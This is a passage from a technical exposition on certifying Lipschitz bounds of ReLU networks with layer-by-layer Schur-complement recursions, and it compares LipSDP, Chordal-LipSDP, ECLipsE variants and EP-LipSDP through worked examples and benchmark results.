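Eliminating the second block of the block matrix leaves M_{l−1} − F·W_lᵀW_l, and eliminating the first leaves I − F·W_lM_{l−1}⁻¹W_lᵀ. If M_{l−1} is positive definite, then by the lemma one of these matrices is positive definite exactly when the other is. The second is positive definite exactly when 1/F exceeds the largest eigenvalue of W_lM_{l−1}⁻¹W_lᵀ, so L can approach the square root of that eigenvalue but not reach it.

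Xu and Sivaranjani state this formula with the largest singular value of W_lᵀW_lM_{l−1}⁻¹. They prove that the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but the second is usually not symmetric, so its largest singular value can exceed its largest eigenvalue. With W_l = (1, 0) and an M_{l−1}⁻¹ with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the correct limit is L = 1, but their formula gives 1.19. Their bound is still valid, but it is looser than necessary.

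### Where the recursion comes from

Xu and Sivaranjani took the lemma for block tridiagonal matrices from a control paper, *Sequential Synthesis of Distributed Controllers for Cascade Interconnected Systems* (Agarwal, Sivaranjani and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies chains of physical systems, with small power grids and platoons of vehicles as motivating examples. Its goal is to guarantee that the whole chain is passive, meaning roughly that the chain never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. Each system interacts only with its direct neighbours, so the matrix that expresses passivity is block tridiagonal.

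Their lemma says that such a matrix, with diagonal blocks P_i and blocks R_i linking each system to the one before, is positive definite if and only if every matrix in the sequence

M_1 = P_1, M_i = P_i − R_iᵀ M_{i−1}⁻¹ R_i

is positive definite. They prove it by building a triangular factor of the large matrix block by block. Putting in P_i = Λ_i and R_i = −½W_iᵀΛ_i, and starting from the input's block I, gives the recursion for networks. (Readers who compare the two papers should use the original. The restatement by Xu and Sivaranjani repeats some block indices, and their proof attaches the weights of layer i − 1 to the block that needs those of layer i, although the recursion they arrive at is correct.)

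Agarwal and colleagues work through the chain in order so that analyzing each system requires only one matrix from its predecessor, which they call the messenger matrix, and no other information about the earlier systems. In their example, they extend a chain from one system to four. When they add the third system, the messenger matrix from the second is enough to show that the longer chain is passive, with no new controller. The fourth needs a controller, but they don't have to repeat the earlier analysis.

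The same reuse is possible for networks. Two networks that share their first ten layers, and the multipliers for them, also share M_1 to M_10. Neighbours in the physical chain influence each other in both directions, while signals in a feedforward network only run forward. The lemma applies to both because it only needs the matrix to be symmetric. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a later extension of the network method, credits both papers for the decomposition.

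### What a stage matrix means

The choice u = −A⁻¹Bw from the proof of the lemma also minimises the form for a given w, since it reduces the first term to zero, leaving wᵀSw. Removing a block of variables from a quadratic form therefore amounts to setting them to their worst case, the values that make the form smallest. Gallier (2019) builds the theory on this minimisation in *The Schur Complement and Symmetric Positive Semidefinite (and Definite) Matrices*.

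For the network, collect the terms of the remainder that involve nothing beyond hidden layer i:

‖Δx‖² − Σ (Δz_jᵀ Λ_j W_j Δz_{j−1} − Δz_jᵀ Λ_j Δz_j), with j running from 1 to i.

For a fixed Δz_i, the minimum of this expression over all changes at earlier layers, including the input, is Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i.

The matrix M_i is all that later steps need from the earlier layers. The remaining terms involve Δz_i and later changes, but not Δz_{i−1} or Δx, so the earlier layers matter only through the least value their terms can take for each Δz_i. M_i gives that value for every Δz_i. Similarly, a route planner can store the shortest route to each junction and discard the others. For a network that reads CIFAR-10 images and has 100 neurons in its first hidden layer, M_1 has 100 rows, and no later calculation needs the 3,072 input coordinates.

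The stage matrices also give a more direct proof of the Lipschitz bound. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) treats each M_i as a way of measuring distance at layer i. For any two actual inputs the slope conditions hold, and the measured distances can then only shrink:

‖Δx‖² ≥ Δz_1ᵀM_1Δz_1 ≥ … ≥ Δz_{l−1}ᵀM_{l−1}Δz_{l−1} ≥ F·‖Δy‖².

By the definition of M_i, Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i is at most Δz_{i−1}ᵀM_{i−1}Δz_{i−1} minus the weighted slope condition of layer i. That condition is never negative, so the value does not increase from one layer to the next. Chaining these inequalities across all layers eliminates the intermediate terms and leaves an inequality between the input and output.

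The norm-product bound follows from a cruder version of this chain. After each layer, this version replaces M_i with m_i·I, where m_i is the smallest factor by which M_i stretches any vector. The best shared multiplier then gives m_i = m_{i−1}/‖W_i‖², and the final condition gives L = ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_l‖. Any improvement over that bound comes from keeping track of how M_i differs between directions.

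### Network A by hand

Network A has W_1 = (1, −1)ᵀ and W_2 = (1, 1), and computes |x|. With Λ_1 = λI, the first stage matrix is

```
[ λ - λ²/4      λ²/4     ]
[ λ²/4          λ - λ²/4 ]
```

M_1 has eigenvalue λ along (1, 1), where both hidden neurons change by the same amount, and λ − λ²/2 along (1, −1), where they change by opposite amounts. So M_1 is positive definite exactly when 0 < λ < 2.

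The output layer adds the outputs of the two neurons, so W_2ᵀW_2 has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The final condition splits into λ − 2F > 0 and λ − λ²/2 > 0. For any λ below 2, the method proves every bound L with L² > 2/λ.

| λ | Eigenvalue of M_1 along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue of M_1 along (1, −1) | Limit for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.155 |
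| 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.095 | 1.026 |
| 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.00995 | 1.003 |

The bound improves as M_1 weakens in the direction that this output layer maps to zero, but an M_1 that is nearly ideal for one output layer can be useless for another. Network B has W_2 = (1, −1), so its output depends only on that direction. The final condition becomes 2F < λ − λ²/2. The right side is largest at λ = 1, which gives the limit L = 2 found earlier.

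The chain of distances shows where a poor multiplier loses accuracy. For the inputs 1 and 0 in network A, Δx = 1, the hidden neurons change by (1, 0), and the output changes by 1. With λ = 1 and F at its limit of 1/2, the three distances are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The first drop occurs because M_1 allows for the worst input change compatible with (1, 0), which is Δx = 0.5 with this multiplier. Such a change would require a ReLU neuron's output to move twice as far as its input. This is impossible, but with λ = 1 the penalty on the violation is too small to rule it out. With λ = 2 and F = 1, the worst case is the actual change, Δx = 1, and all three distances equal 1.

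### Singular stage matrices

At λ = 2, every entry of M_1 is 1. Its quadratic form is (Δp + Δq)², which is zero along (1, −1), so M_1 is positive semidefinite but has no inverse. The quadratic form of M_1 − F·W_2ᵀW_2 is also zero along (1, −1), so the strict final condition fails for every F. The non-strict joint condition still holds with F = 1, as found earlier.

A small change to the lemma covers this case. If the eliminated block A is positive definite, the whole matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when S is, by the same completed square. In network A, the only eliminated block is I, so M_1 does not need to be inverted. The final matrix M_1 − W_2ᵀW_2 is zero, which is positive semidefinite.

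Requiring strict inequalities does not worsen the best obtainable bound. The joint matrix is affine in F and the multipliers, so averaging any solution of the non-strict joint condition with a small share of a strictly positive solution makes the matrix positive definite. As that share shrinks, F approaches its original value. Xu and Sivaranjani show that strictly positive solutions always exist if no weight matrix is zero. For network A, this averaging means using λ = 1.99 instead of 2.

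A singular stage matrix is a problem when another hidden layer follows it, because the recursion then needs its inverse. Gallier gives the general rule. A symmetric matrix with blocks A, B and C is positive semidefinite if and only if A is positive semidefinite, every column of B lies in the range of A, and C − BᵀA†B is positive semidefinite. Here A† is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts A on its range and is zero on its null space. Without the range condition, the quadratic form could have a linear term along a direction in which A is zero, and moving far enough in that direction would make the form arbitrarily negative.

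Both outcomes appear if we extend each of the two small networks with a third weight matrix, equal to 1, and another ReLU neuron with multiplier μ. The first hidden layer keeps λ = 2.

- Behind network A, the new neuron computes ReLU(p + q), which is still |x|. The linking block is −(μ/2)·(1, 1)ᵀ, which lies in the range of M_1. Every entry of the pseudo-inverse is 1/4, so M_2 = μ − μ²/4. With μ = 2 this equals 1, and L = 1 follows.
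- Behind network B, the new neuron computes ReLU(p − q), which is ReLU(x). The linking block is −(μ/2)·(1, −1)ᵀ, exactly the flat direction. If Δp = t, Δq = −t and the new neuron changes by 1, the form contains the term −2μt and nothing that grows with t to balance it. Neither this μ nor any other gives a bound.

A program that replaced the inverse with a pseudo-inverse and skipped the range condition would go badly wrong in the second case. The pseudo-inverse sends (1, −1) to zero, so the formula would return M_2 = μ. Since μ can be as large as one likes, the program would "prove" an L arbitrarily close to zero for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Strict inequalities rule this out in exact arithmetic, because the elimination halts at the singular matrix. (Nearly singular matrices raise the separate problem of rounding errors, which a later section covers.)

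### Starting from the output

Nothing in the lemma favours the input side. Eliminating the last hidden layer first gives

N_{l−1} = Λ_{l−1} − F · W_lᵀW_l,

N_{i−1} = Λ_{i−1} − ¼ · W_iᵀ Λ_i N_i⁻¹ Λ_i W_i for i = l − 1 down to 1, with Λ_0 = I.

The joint matrix is positive definite if and only if N_{l−1}, …, N_0 are all positive definite. The quadratic form of N_i is again a minimum, now over the changes at all later hidden layers. In network A, N_1 has eigenvalues λ − 2F along (1, 1) and λ along (1, −1), and N_0 is the scalar 1 − λ/2. These are all positive exactly when 2F < λ < 2, as before.

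Removing layers from the input side requires F only at the last step, so one pass finds the best L for the given multipliers. If we start from the output side, we need F at the first step and have to repeat the pass for each new candidate for L.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* eliminates layers in both directions, with the signs reversed and 2Λ in place of Λ. In that paper, the network controls a physical system, and the block for the network's input is an unknown matrix instead of the I in the Lipschitz problem. Eliminating layers from the output side leaves that block until last. If the multipliers and the other linking terms are fixed, the condition on the whole network reduces to a single inequality for the unknown block.

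### Two uses of the same lemma

Papers in this field often use the Schur complement for two opposite purposes within a few pages. The network with one neuron and Lipschitz constant 3 shows both. Eliminating its input reduced the condition on a two by two matrix to the scalar inequality λ − 9F − λ²/4 ≥ 0, where λ is squared, although it entered the matrix linearly. Applied in reverse, the lemma turns an inequality containing λ² into a linear matrix inequality, but with a larger matrix.

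Gallier illustrates the second use with the constraint ‖Ax + b‖² ≤ cᵀx + d, which is quadratic in x. It holds exactly when the matrix

```
[ I             Ax + b   ]
[ (Ax + b)ᵀ     cᵀx + d  ]
```

is semidefinite, and every entry of that matrix is affine in x. He notes that this trick is a standard way to convert nonlinear problems into semidefinite programs. The control paper by Agarwal and colleagues contains both uses as well: elimination to pass from one system to the next, and a remark that Schur complements make the nonlinear conditions for designing a controller linear.

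In the layer-by-layer method the second use arises when Λ_i is still unknown and M_{i−1} is already fixed. Xu and Sivaranjani then look for a Λ_i such that, for a number c as large as possible,

Λ_i − ¼ · Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i − c · W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1}

is positive definite. The middle term is quadratic in Λ_i, so a semidefinite solver cannot take the condition as it stands. One remedy is to put the eliminated layer back:

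```
[ M_{i-1}          -1/2 W_iᵀ Λ_i                ]
[ -1/2 Λ_i W_i      Λ_i - c W_{i+1}ᵀ W_{i+1}    ]
```

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* uses this form. To keep singular blocks off the diagonal, Xu and Sivaranjani instead place I in one corner and the square root of W_iM_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀ, multiplied by ½Λ_i, beside it. The same Λ_i and c satisfy both versions, but for the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network with 100 neurons, the first version has 3,172 rows and the second has 200.

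Linearising works for one layer's multipliers at a time. It doesn't make the recursion linear in all of them together. With one neuron per layer and all weights equal to 1, the first two stages are

M_1 = λ_1 − λ_1²/4 and M_2 = λ_2 − λ_2²/(4λ_1 − λ_1²).

Once λ_1 is fixed, the condition on M_2 is quadratic in λ_2, and applying the lemma makes it linear. If λ_1 is also unknown, the block M_1 that the lemma reintroduces is quadratic in λ_1, so the lemma must be applied to it as well. Repeating this at every stage rebuilds the joint matrix.

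The problem is still convex in the unknowns, although the formulas look nonlinear. For each fixed Δz_i, Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i is a minimum of expressions linear in the multipliers, so it is concave in them. The multipliers and F that pass every stage are also exactly those that satisfy the joint LMI, whose solutions form a convex set. But the stages remain coupled, because a value of λ_1 that makes M_1 as large as possible in one direction may leave it small in a direction where the stage involving λ_2 requires it to be large.

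## Choosing the multipliers, jointly or layer by layer

The recursion checks multipliers already chosen, and the quality of the bound depends on that choice. A network with 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 10,000 multipliers, and a good value for one layer depends on the weights of the layers after it. Methods for choosing them differ mainly in how many later layers they consider. A program that accounts for all the later layers finds the best bound the joint condition can prove, but becomes slow on deep networks. A formula that uses only the current and earlier layers takes a fraction of a second.

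### Solving for all layers together

Since the recursion is not linear in all the multipliers at once, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer put another unknown, a symmetric matrix X_i, in the place of each stage matrix. In the notation used here, they require that

```
[ X_{i-1}          -1/2 W_iᵀ Λ_i ]
[ -1/2 Λ_i W_i      Λ_i - X_i    ]
```

be positive semidefinite for every hidden layer i, with X_0 = I, and that X_{l−1} − F·W_lᵀW_l be positive semidefinite at the end. All entries are affine in the unknowns. Together these inequalities form one semidefinite program, but no matrix in it covers more than two layers.

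The idea comes from dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by giving each step a value function. Here the value function of layer i takes two possible output vectors of that layer and returns the squared distance between the scores that the remaining layers compute from them. With exact value functions, the method would find the exact Lipschitz constant. But a computer can't search over all functions of two vectors, so Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer allow only quadratic ones, Δz_iᵀX_iΔz_i, and use the slope condition to account for each activation.

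Network B's output depends on the hidden layer only through p − q, so its exact value function, (Δp − Δq)², is already quadratic. Of the two simplifications, the slope condition therefore accounts for the whole factor of 2 between the certified bound and the true constant.

Splitting the joint condition in this way loses nothing. To see that the small inequalities imply the large one, put each small matrix in the rows and columns of its two layers and add them all up, together with the final one. The −X_i from layer i cancels the +X_i from the next inequality, and the sum is exactly the joint matrix. Conversely, if the joint matrix is positive definite, we can set X_i = M_i. The Schur complement of each small matrix is then

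Λ_i − ¼ · Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i − M_i = 0,

so the small matrix is semidefinite, and the last inequality is the final condition of the recursion. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer also prove the converse for a joint matrix that is only semidefinite, by removing the directions in which a block is zero before they take its Schur complement. The best bound is therefore the same as that of LipSDP.

The stage matrix M_i is the largest X_i that the earlier layers allow. The solver may choose a smaller X_i, as long as it is still large enough for the later layers.

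*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) reached the same split through graph theory. The joint matrix has a graph with one vertex for each row, and an edge connects two vertices if the corresponding entry can be nonzero. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to each other. By a theorem on sparse matrices, a matrix whose graph is chordal is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each with nonzero entries only in the rows and columns of one maximal clique.

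For the joint matrix, the maximal cliques are the pairs of neighbouring layers. Consecutive pairs share one layer, and X_i describes how the diagonal block of that layer is divided between them. Xu and Sivaranjani also mention Newton and Papachristodoulou, who used sparsity for neural network verification in 2021.

The theorem requires a chordal pattern. If four layers of one neuron each formed a ring, with a link from the fourth back to the first, the matrix could have √2 in each diagonal entry, 1, 1, 1 and −1 in the entries for the four links, and 0 elsewhere. This matrix is positive semidefinite, but it can't be split into positive semidefinite two by two blocks, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. Each block would have 1 or −1 off the diagonal, so its diagonal entries would have to add up to at least 2. The four blocks would need a total of at least 8, but the matrix's diagonal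 adds up to only about 5.66.

Xue and colleagues tested their program, Chordal-LipSDP, on 50 random networks with 10 to 50 neurons per layer and 5 to 50 layers. It was much faster than LipSDP on deep networks, especially beyond 20 layers. They also reported tighter bounds from coupling the multipliers of nearby neurons. The decomposition is valid, but these bounds rely on the same false inequality as LipSDP-Network. Xue and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote added after publication that in general only the uncoupled version certifies the Lipschitz constant.

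Splitting the large matrix inequality adds unknowns. For a layer of 64 neurons, X_i has 2,080 independent entries, while Λ_i has 64. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer compared the two approaches on random networks. LipSDP with its single large matrix was faster up to a depth of eight layers, and the split version was faster on deeper networks. Splitting only between groups of layers, with an X_i at each boundary, can be faster still, and every grouping gives the same bound. For a network of 32 layers, groups of four were fastest when each layer had 32 neurons, and groups of eight were fastest when each had 64.

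The solver still has to hold the unknowns of all layers in memory. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* applied a chordal decomposition to a related but larger problem, in which the network controls a physical system. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the decomposed program could be solved for networks of 60 layers with 50 neurons each but ran out of memory at 80 layers, as did the program with one large matrix.

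### One small program per layer

ECLipsE, the more accurate of two algorithms by Xu and Sivaranjani, chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, from the input to the output. To follow it, write

G_i = W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ, so that M_i = Λ_i − ¼ · Λ_i G_i Λ_i.

Everything that layer i inherits from the earlier layers is in G_i. If G_i is smaller, M_i is larger for any given Λ_i, and this in turn makes G_{i+1} smaller. At the output, the limit for L² is the largest eigenvalue of G_l. So the aim is to keep these matrices small all the way through, and ECLipsE does this as follows:

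1. Start with M_0 = I.
2. At hidden layer i, find the diagonal matrix Λ_i for which M_i − c · W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} stays positive definite with the largest possible c. The previous section showed how to write this as a small semidefinite program.
3. Compute M_i from Λ_i and go on to the next layer.
4. After the last hidden layer, take the square root of the largest eigenvalue of G_l as the bound.

The largest c is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of G_{i+1}, so step 2 makes that eigenvalue as small as possible. At the last hidden layer, c is F itself, so the choice there is the best one for the given earlier multipliers. With one hidden layer there are no earlier multipliers, so ECLipsE solves the same problem as LipSDP-Neuron. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the two methods gave the same bound to three decimals on all five networks with one hidden layer. On network A, c approaches 1 as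 λ approaches 2, and the bound approaches the exact constant of 1.

With more hidden layers the choice is greedy, because the program for layer i contains W_{i+1} but none of the later weights. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. W_1 doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, W_2 is the identity, and W_3 = (0, 1) keeps only the second coordinate. The network's Lipschitz constant is 1.

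At the first hidden layer, the first coordinate limits c to 1/4. Any multiplier between 0.27 and 3.73 for the second neuron achieves this value, so all of them are optimal for that layer's program. But only the second neuron affects the output. The final bound is 1 if its multiplier is 2, and rises to 2 at either end of the range. A joint program would give 2 for the multiplier because it includes W_3. Standard interior-point solvers tend to return a point near the middle of such a range, so ECLipsE would probably do well here, but its criterion doesn't guarantee this.

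### A formula for a shared multiplier

ECLipsE-Fast, the second algorithm in the same paper, needs no semidefinite program. It gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier λ_i and ignores the next layer. Let g_i be the largest eigenvalue of G_i. The smallest eigenvalue of M_i = λI − ¼λ²G_i is then

λ − λ²g_i/4.

This is a parabola in λ that peaks at λ = 2/g_i, where its value is 1/g_i. The rule is therefore

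λ_i = 2 / σ_max(W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ),

where σ_max is the largest singular value, which for this matrix equals g_i. The choice makes M_i as large as possible in its weakest direction and always keeps it positive definite.

Xu and Sivaranjani end their proof by stating that M_i equals I/g_i. In fact, M_i is at least I/g_i, with equality only if G_i is a multiple of the identity. If equality held at every layer, the method would return the norm-product bound. The corrected inequality implies that g_{i+1} is at most ‖W_{i+1}‖² · g_i, so ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than the norm-product bound.

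For networks A and B, g_1 = 2 and the rule gives λ = 1. This is the best choice for B, where it proves L = 2. For A it proves only L = √2, although values of λ near 2 would prove a bound near 1. The two networks differ only in W_2, which the rule does not use.

### What the shortcuts save and what they lose

Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that solving an LMI with *a* rows and *b* unknowns takes on the order of *a*³ + *a*²*b*² operations. For a network with *n* hidden layers of *m* neurons, LipSDP-Neuron has about *nm* rows and *nm* unknowns. ECLipsE solves *n* programs, each with about *m* rows and *m* unknowns. ECLipsE-Fast needs only standard matrix computations, which take about *m*³ operations per layer.

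| Method | Operations | Factor if depth doubles | Factor if width doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | n⁴m⁴ | 16 | 16 |
| ECLipsE | nm⁴ | 2 | 16 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | nm³ | 2 | 8 |

These estimates are rough. With 100 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 89 seconds for 10 layers and 789 seconds for 20, about nine times as long. But the estimates correctly predict that working layer by layer removes most of the computing time added by depth, and that ECLipsE still becomes slow on wide networks.

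The main experiments used 40 random ReLU networks with four inputs, one output, 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer. Xu and Sivaranjani scaled each weight matrix so that its largest singular value was a random number between 0.4 and 1.8. They ran their algorithms on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and set a time limit of 15 minutes. The table shows results for 80 neurons per layer and gives each bound as a fraction of the norm-product bound. "No result" means the method exceeded the time limit at this depth or a smaller one.

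| Layers | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7652 (28 s) | 0.8808 (0.05 s) | 0.7648 (303 s) | 0.8778 (125 s) |
| 30 | 0.7376 (43 s) | 0.8637 (0.06 s) | no result | 0.8611 (393 s) |
| 50 | 0.6699 (82 s) | 0.8234 (0.09 s) | no result | no result |
| 100 | 0.5571 (157 s) | 0.7511 (0.14 s) | no result | no result |

The greedy choice loosened the bound very little on these networks. Wherever both methods finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% above LipSDP-Neuron's. Sharing one multiplier per layer loosened the bound far more. On a network with 50 layers of 20 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron gave 0.379 and ECLipsE 0.382, while LipSDP-Layer gave 0.619 even though it optimised all layers together. ECLipsE-Fast came close to LipSDP-Layer, at 0.621, so most of its looseness comes from sharing multipliers rather than from using a formula.

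ECLipsE scales poorly with layer width. In a second set of tests, with 50 layers and a limit of 30 minutes, it took 6.5 minutes at 150 neurons per layer and 23 minutes at 200, and failed to finish at 300. Splitting the network into pieces of five layers and applying LipSDP-Neuron to each took about as long at 200 neurons and also failed at 300, with slightly looser bounds where it finished. ECLipsE-Fast took 1.3 seconds at 300 neurons and 16 seconds at 1,000, but its bound at 1,000 neurons was 0.912 times the norm-product bound, an improvement of less than 9%.

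The paper's report that CPLip, Combettes and Pesquet's method, gave the most accurate bounds on small networks is doubtful. Wherever CPLip finished, its printed bound is almost exactly half that of LipSDP-Layer, for example 0.469 against 0.938, or 1.885 against 3.770. It looks like the CPLip column is missing a factor of two. If so, CPLip was no tighter than LipSDP-Layer and looser than ECLipsE. At 20 layers, CPLip finished within the limit only for the two narrowest networks.

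A fairer test of speed would have included Chordal-LipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani left it out because its coupled versions are invalid, but the uncoupled version is valid. It computes the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron and is faster on deep networks. ECLipsE's speed advantage over the fastest exact method is therefore probably smaller than in the table.

All of the deep networks in these tests had random weights. The only trained networks were four three-layer digit classifiers, on which all the methods gave similar bounds. In trained deep networks, the weights of different layers depend on each other, which could make a greedy choice loosen the bound more, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

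### Other formulas for the multipliers

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for formulas that are as fast as ECLipsE-Fast but give tighter bounds. They start from the observation that, for positive multipliers, M_i is positive definite exactly when Λ_i⁻¹ − ¼G_i is. The task at each layer is therefore to find a diagonal matrix that exceeds ¼G_i, and there are several cheap ways to do so:

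- ECLipsE-SN keeps one shared multiplier but sets it to 2c/g_i, where c can be any number between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1.
- ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, 2c divided by the sum of the absolute values in that neuron's row of G_i, again with c between 0 and 2. It relies on Gershgorin's circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.
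- ECLipsE-GCS does the same after rescaling the rows and columns of G_i, by default with its diagonal entries.
- ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of G_i separately. A neuron whose diagonal entry is d gets the multiplier 4/(d + c·s), where s is the largest singular value of G_i with its diagonal set to zero, and c is any number above 1.

Giving each neuron its own multiplier can tighten the bound considerably. In the earlier network, where each of two matrices doubles a different coordinate, the true constant is 2 and the norm-product bound is 4. G_1 is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. ECLipsE-Fast uses the multiplier 1/2 for both neurons and gives L = 3.02. The best shared multiplier, which ECLipsE-SN finds at c = 1.6, gives 2.5. ECLipsE-GC with c = 1 uses the multipliers 1/2 and 2 and gives the exact constant. This works because G_1 has no off-diagonal entries. If a row has many, their absolute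 values can add up to far more than g_i, which makes the multiplier too small.

Syed and Hu also explain why no value of c is best for every network. The best multiplier for the last hidden layer depends on the output matrix, and none of these formulas uses that matrix. For example, ECLipsE-SN sets λ = c in both networks A and B, so values of c close to 2 are best for A and c = 1 is best for B.

Their experiments used the trained digit classifiers from Xu and Sivaranjani's paper and random networks generated with the same code. Some of the resulting bounds on the Lipschitz constant are below.

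| Network | Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 |
| Trained, 3 layers of 400 neurons | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 neurons | 74.57 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 |

ECLipsE-Shift was best on all four trained networks, while ECLipsE-GC was worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of them. On the deep random networks, ECLipsE-GC was best at every depth and width tested. For ECLipsE-SN, setting c = 1.3 tightened the bounds on the trained networks but loosened them on the random ones.

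Xu and Sivaranjani's tables give the same value of 74.57 for ECLipsE-Fast at this size, and the values at other depths match too, so the two papers evidently used the same random networks. Their results can therefore be compared directly, though neither paper does so. For the network in the last row of the table, the norm-product bound is 95.26 and ECLipsE's is 57.73. ECLipsE-GC thus closes about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE without solving a semidefinite program.

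Since it is hard to know in advance which formula will do best, Syed and Hu recommend computing all of them for several values of c and keeping the smallest bound. Each run proves its own bound, so the smallest one is valid. The runs take little time, because each formula takes about as long as ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS are even faster, since they replace the singular value at each layer with sums. The formulas can also be mixed, because the condition is linear in Λ_i⁻¹ and any weighted average of two valid choices is therefore valid too.

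### First-order methods and the largest networks

Layer-by-layer methods give up the guarantee of reaching LipSDP's best bound. In 2024 Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed EP-LipSDP, a formulation that keeps this guarantee and uses less memory. It rewrites LipSDP as an optimisation problem involving the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix, because such a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when that eigenvalue is not negative. The new problem has the same optimal bound, and can be solved by first-order methods, which improve a solution step by step using only gradients.

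Interior-point solvers factorise large matrices at every step, but finding an extreme eigenvalue only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors repeatedly. For the joint matrix, each of these products uses only multiplications by the weight matrices and multipliers of single layers.

Two papers report conflicting results for LipDiff, the algorithm that solves EP-LipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani tested it on a machine with two data-centre graphics processors. With 80 neurons per layer, its bounds were 1.7 times the norm-product bound at 20 layers and 156 times at 30. On one network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, its bound was over 2.6 million times the norm-product bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which shares an author with the EP-LipSDP paper, reports better results from LipDiff than from ECLipsE or any of the formulas. A first-order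 method can return a very poor bound if it stops too early, so different settings may explain the conflict, but neither paper investigates it.

The 2026 paper has the widest comparison of these methods so far. It reports bounds on how strongly a control loop containing the network amplifies disturbances. In one test, the only information about the network used in the calculation is its Lipschitz bound L. A smaller L can only lower the result, so the test also ranks the Lipschitz bounds. The networks had 50 neurons per layer, and all methods ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a one-hour limit.

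| Method | 20 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | 7.35 | out of memory |
| ECLipsE | 7.86 | 7.67 | over one hour |
| ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 9.38 | 9.86 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 10.44 | 14.42 | 9.53 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 10.75 | 14.74 | 10.61 |

(Each depth is a different network, so only the numbers within a column are comparable.)

ECLipsE did worse than EP-LipSDP here, by a wider margin than its 1% loss in the 2024 tests. With a second physical system and 100 layers, the results were 10.81 for ECLipsE and 9.72 for EP-LipSDP. Part of the difference may come from how the loop responds to L, but the greedy choice probably worsens the result more on some networks than the original experiments indicated.

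The largest networks in these comparisons have 5,000 layers and 250,000 neurons. Storing the joint matrix in full would take about 500 GB. ECLipsE needs no more memory for a deeper network, but it solves one semidefinite program per layer, and 5,000 of them took more than an hour. Only the closed formulas finished, and we don't know how far their bounds are above LipSDP's best bound, because no method that reaches that bound has handled a network this deep.

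## What success and failure of the recursion prove

The recursion can be run with a free bound or a prescribed one. With a free bound, we choose multipliers, run through the layers and accept whatever L comes out. With a prescribed bound, we fix L in advance and test whether the recursion can prove it. Certification often calls for a prescribed bound. For example, an image with margin 2 has a certified radius of 0.435 only if L is at most 2/(1.414 × 0.435) = 3.25. A run with a free bound can always succeed, so we learn about the network only from the size of L. A run with a prescribed bound can fail even if the network satisfies the bound.

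### Any multipliers that pass give a valid bound

Suppose some diagonal matrices Λ_1 to Λ_{l−1} make every stage matrix from M_1 to M_{l−1} positive definite. Then any L whose square exceeds the largest eigenvalue of W_l M_{l−1}⁻¹ W_lᵀ satisfies the final condition, so the joint matrix is positive definite and L is a valid bound. The proof doesn't depend on how the multipliers were chosen, so they can come from a solver, a formula or a guess. Syed and Hu state the result as a theorem in this general form and derive all their formulas from it.

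Their theorem doesn't require nonnegative multipliers, although the Lipschitz proof depends on them. The recursion enforces this by itself. With G_i = W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ as before,

Λ_i = M_i + ¼ · Λ_i G_i Λ_i.

If M_i is positive definite, the right side is too, so every diagonal entry of Λ_i is positive. Stage i therefore fails if any of these multipliers is negative.

### With a free bound, suitable multipliers always exist

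Assume that M_{i−1} is positive definite and give all neurons in layer i the same multiplier λ. The smallest eigenvalue of M_i is then λ − λ²g_i/4, where g_i is the largest eigenvalue of G_i. It is positive exactly when

0 < λ < 4/g_i.

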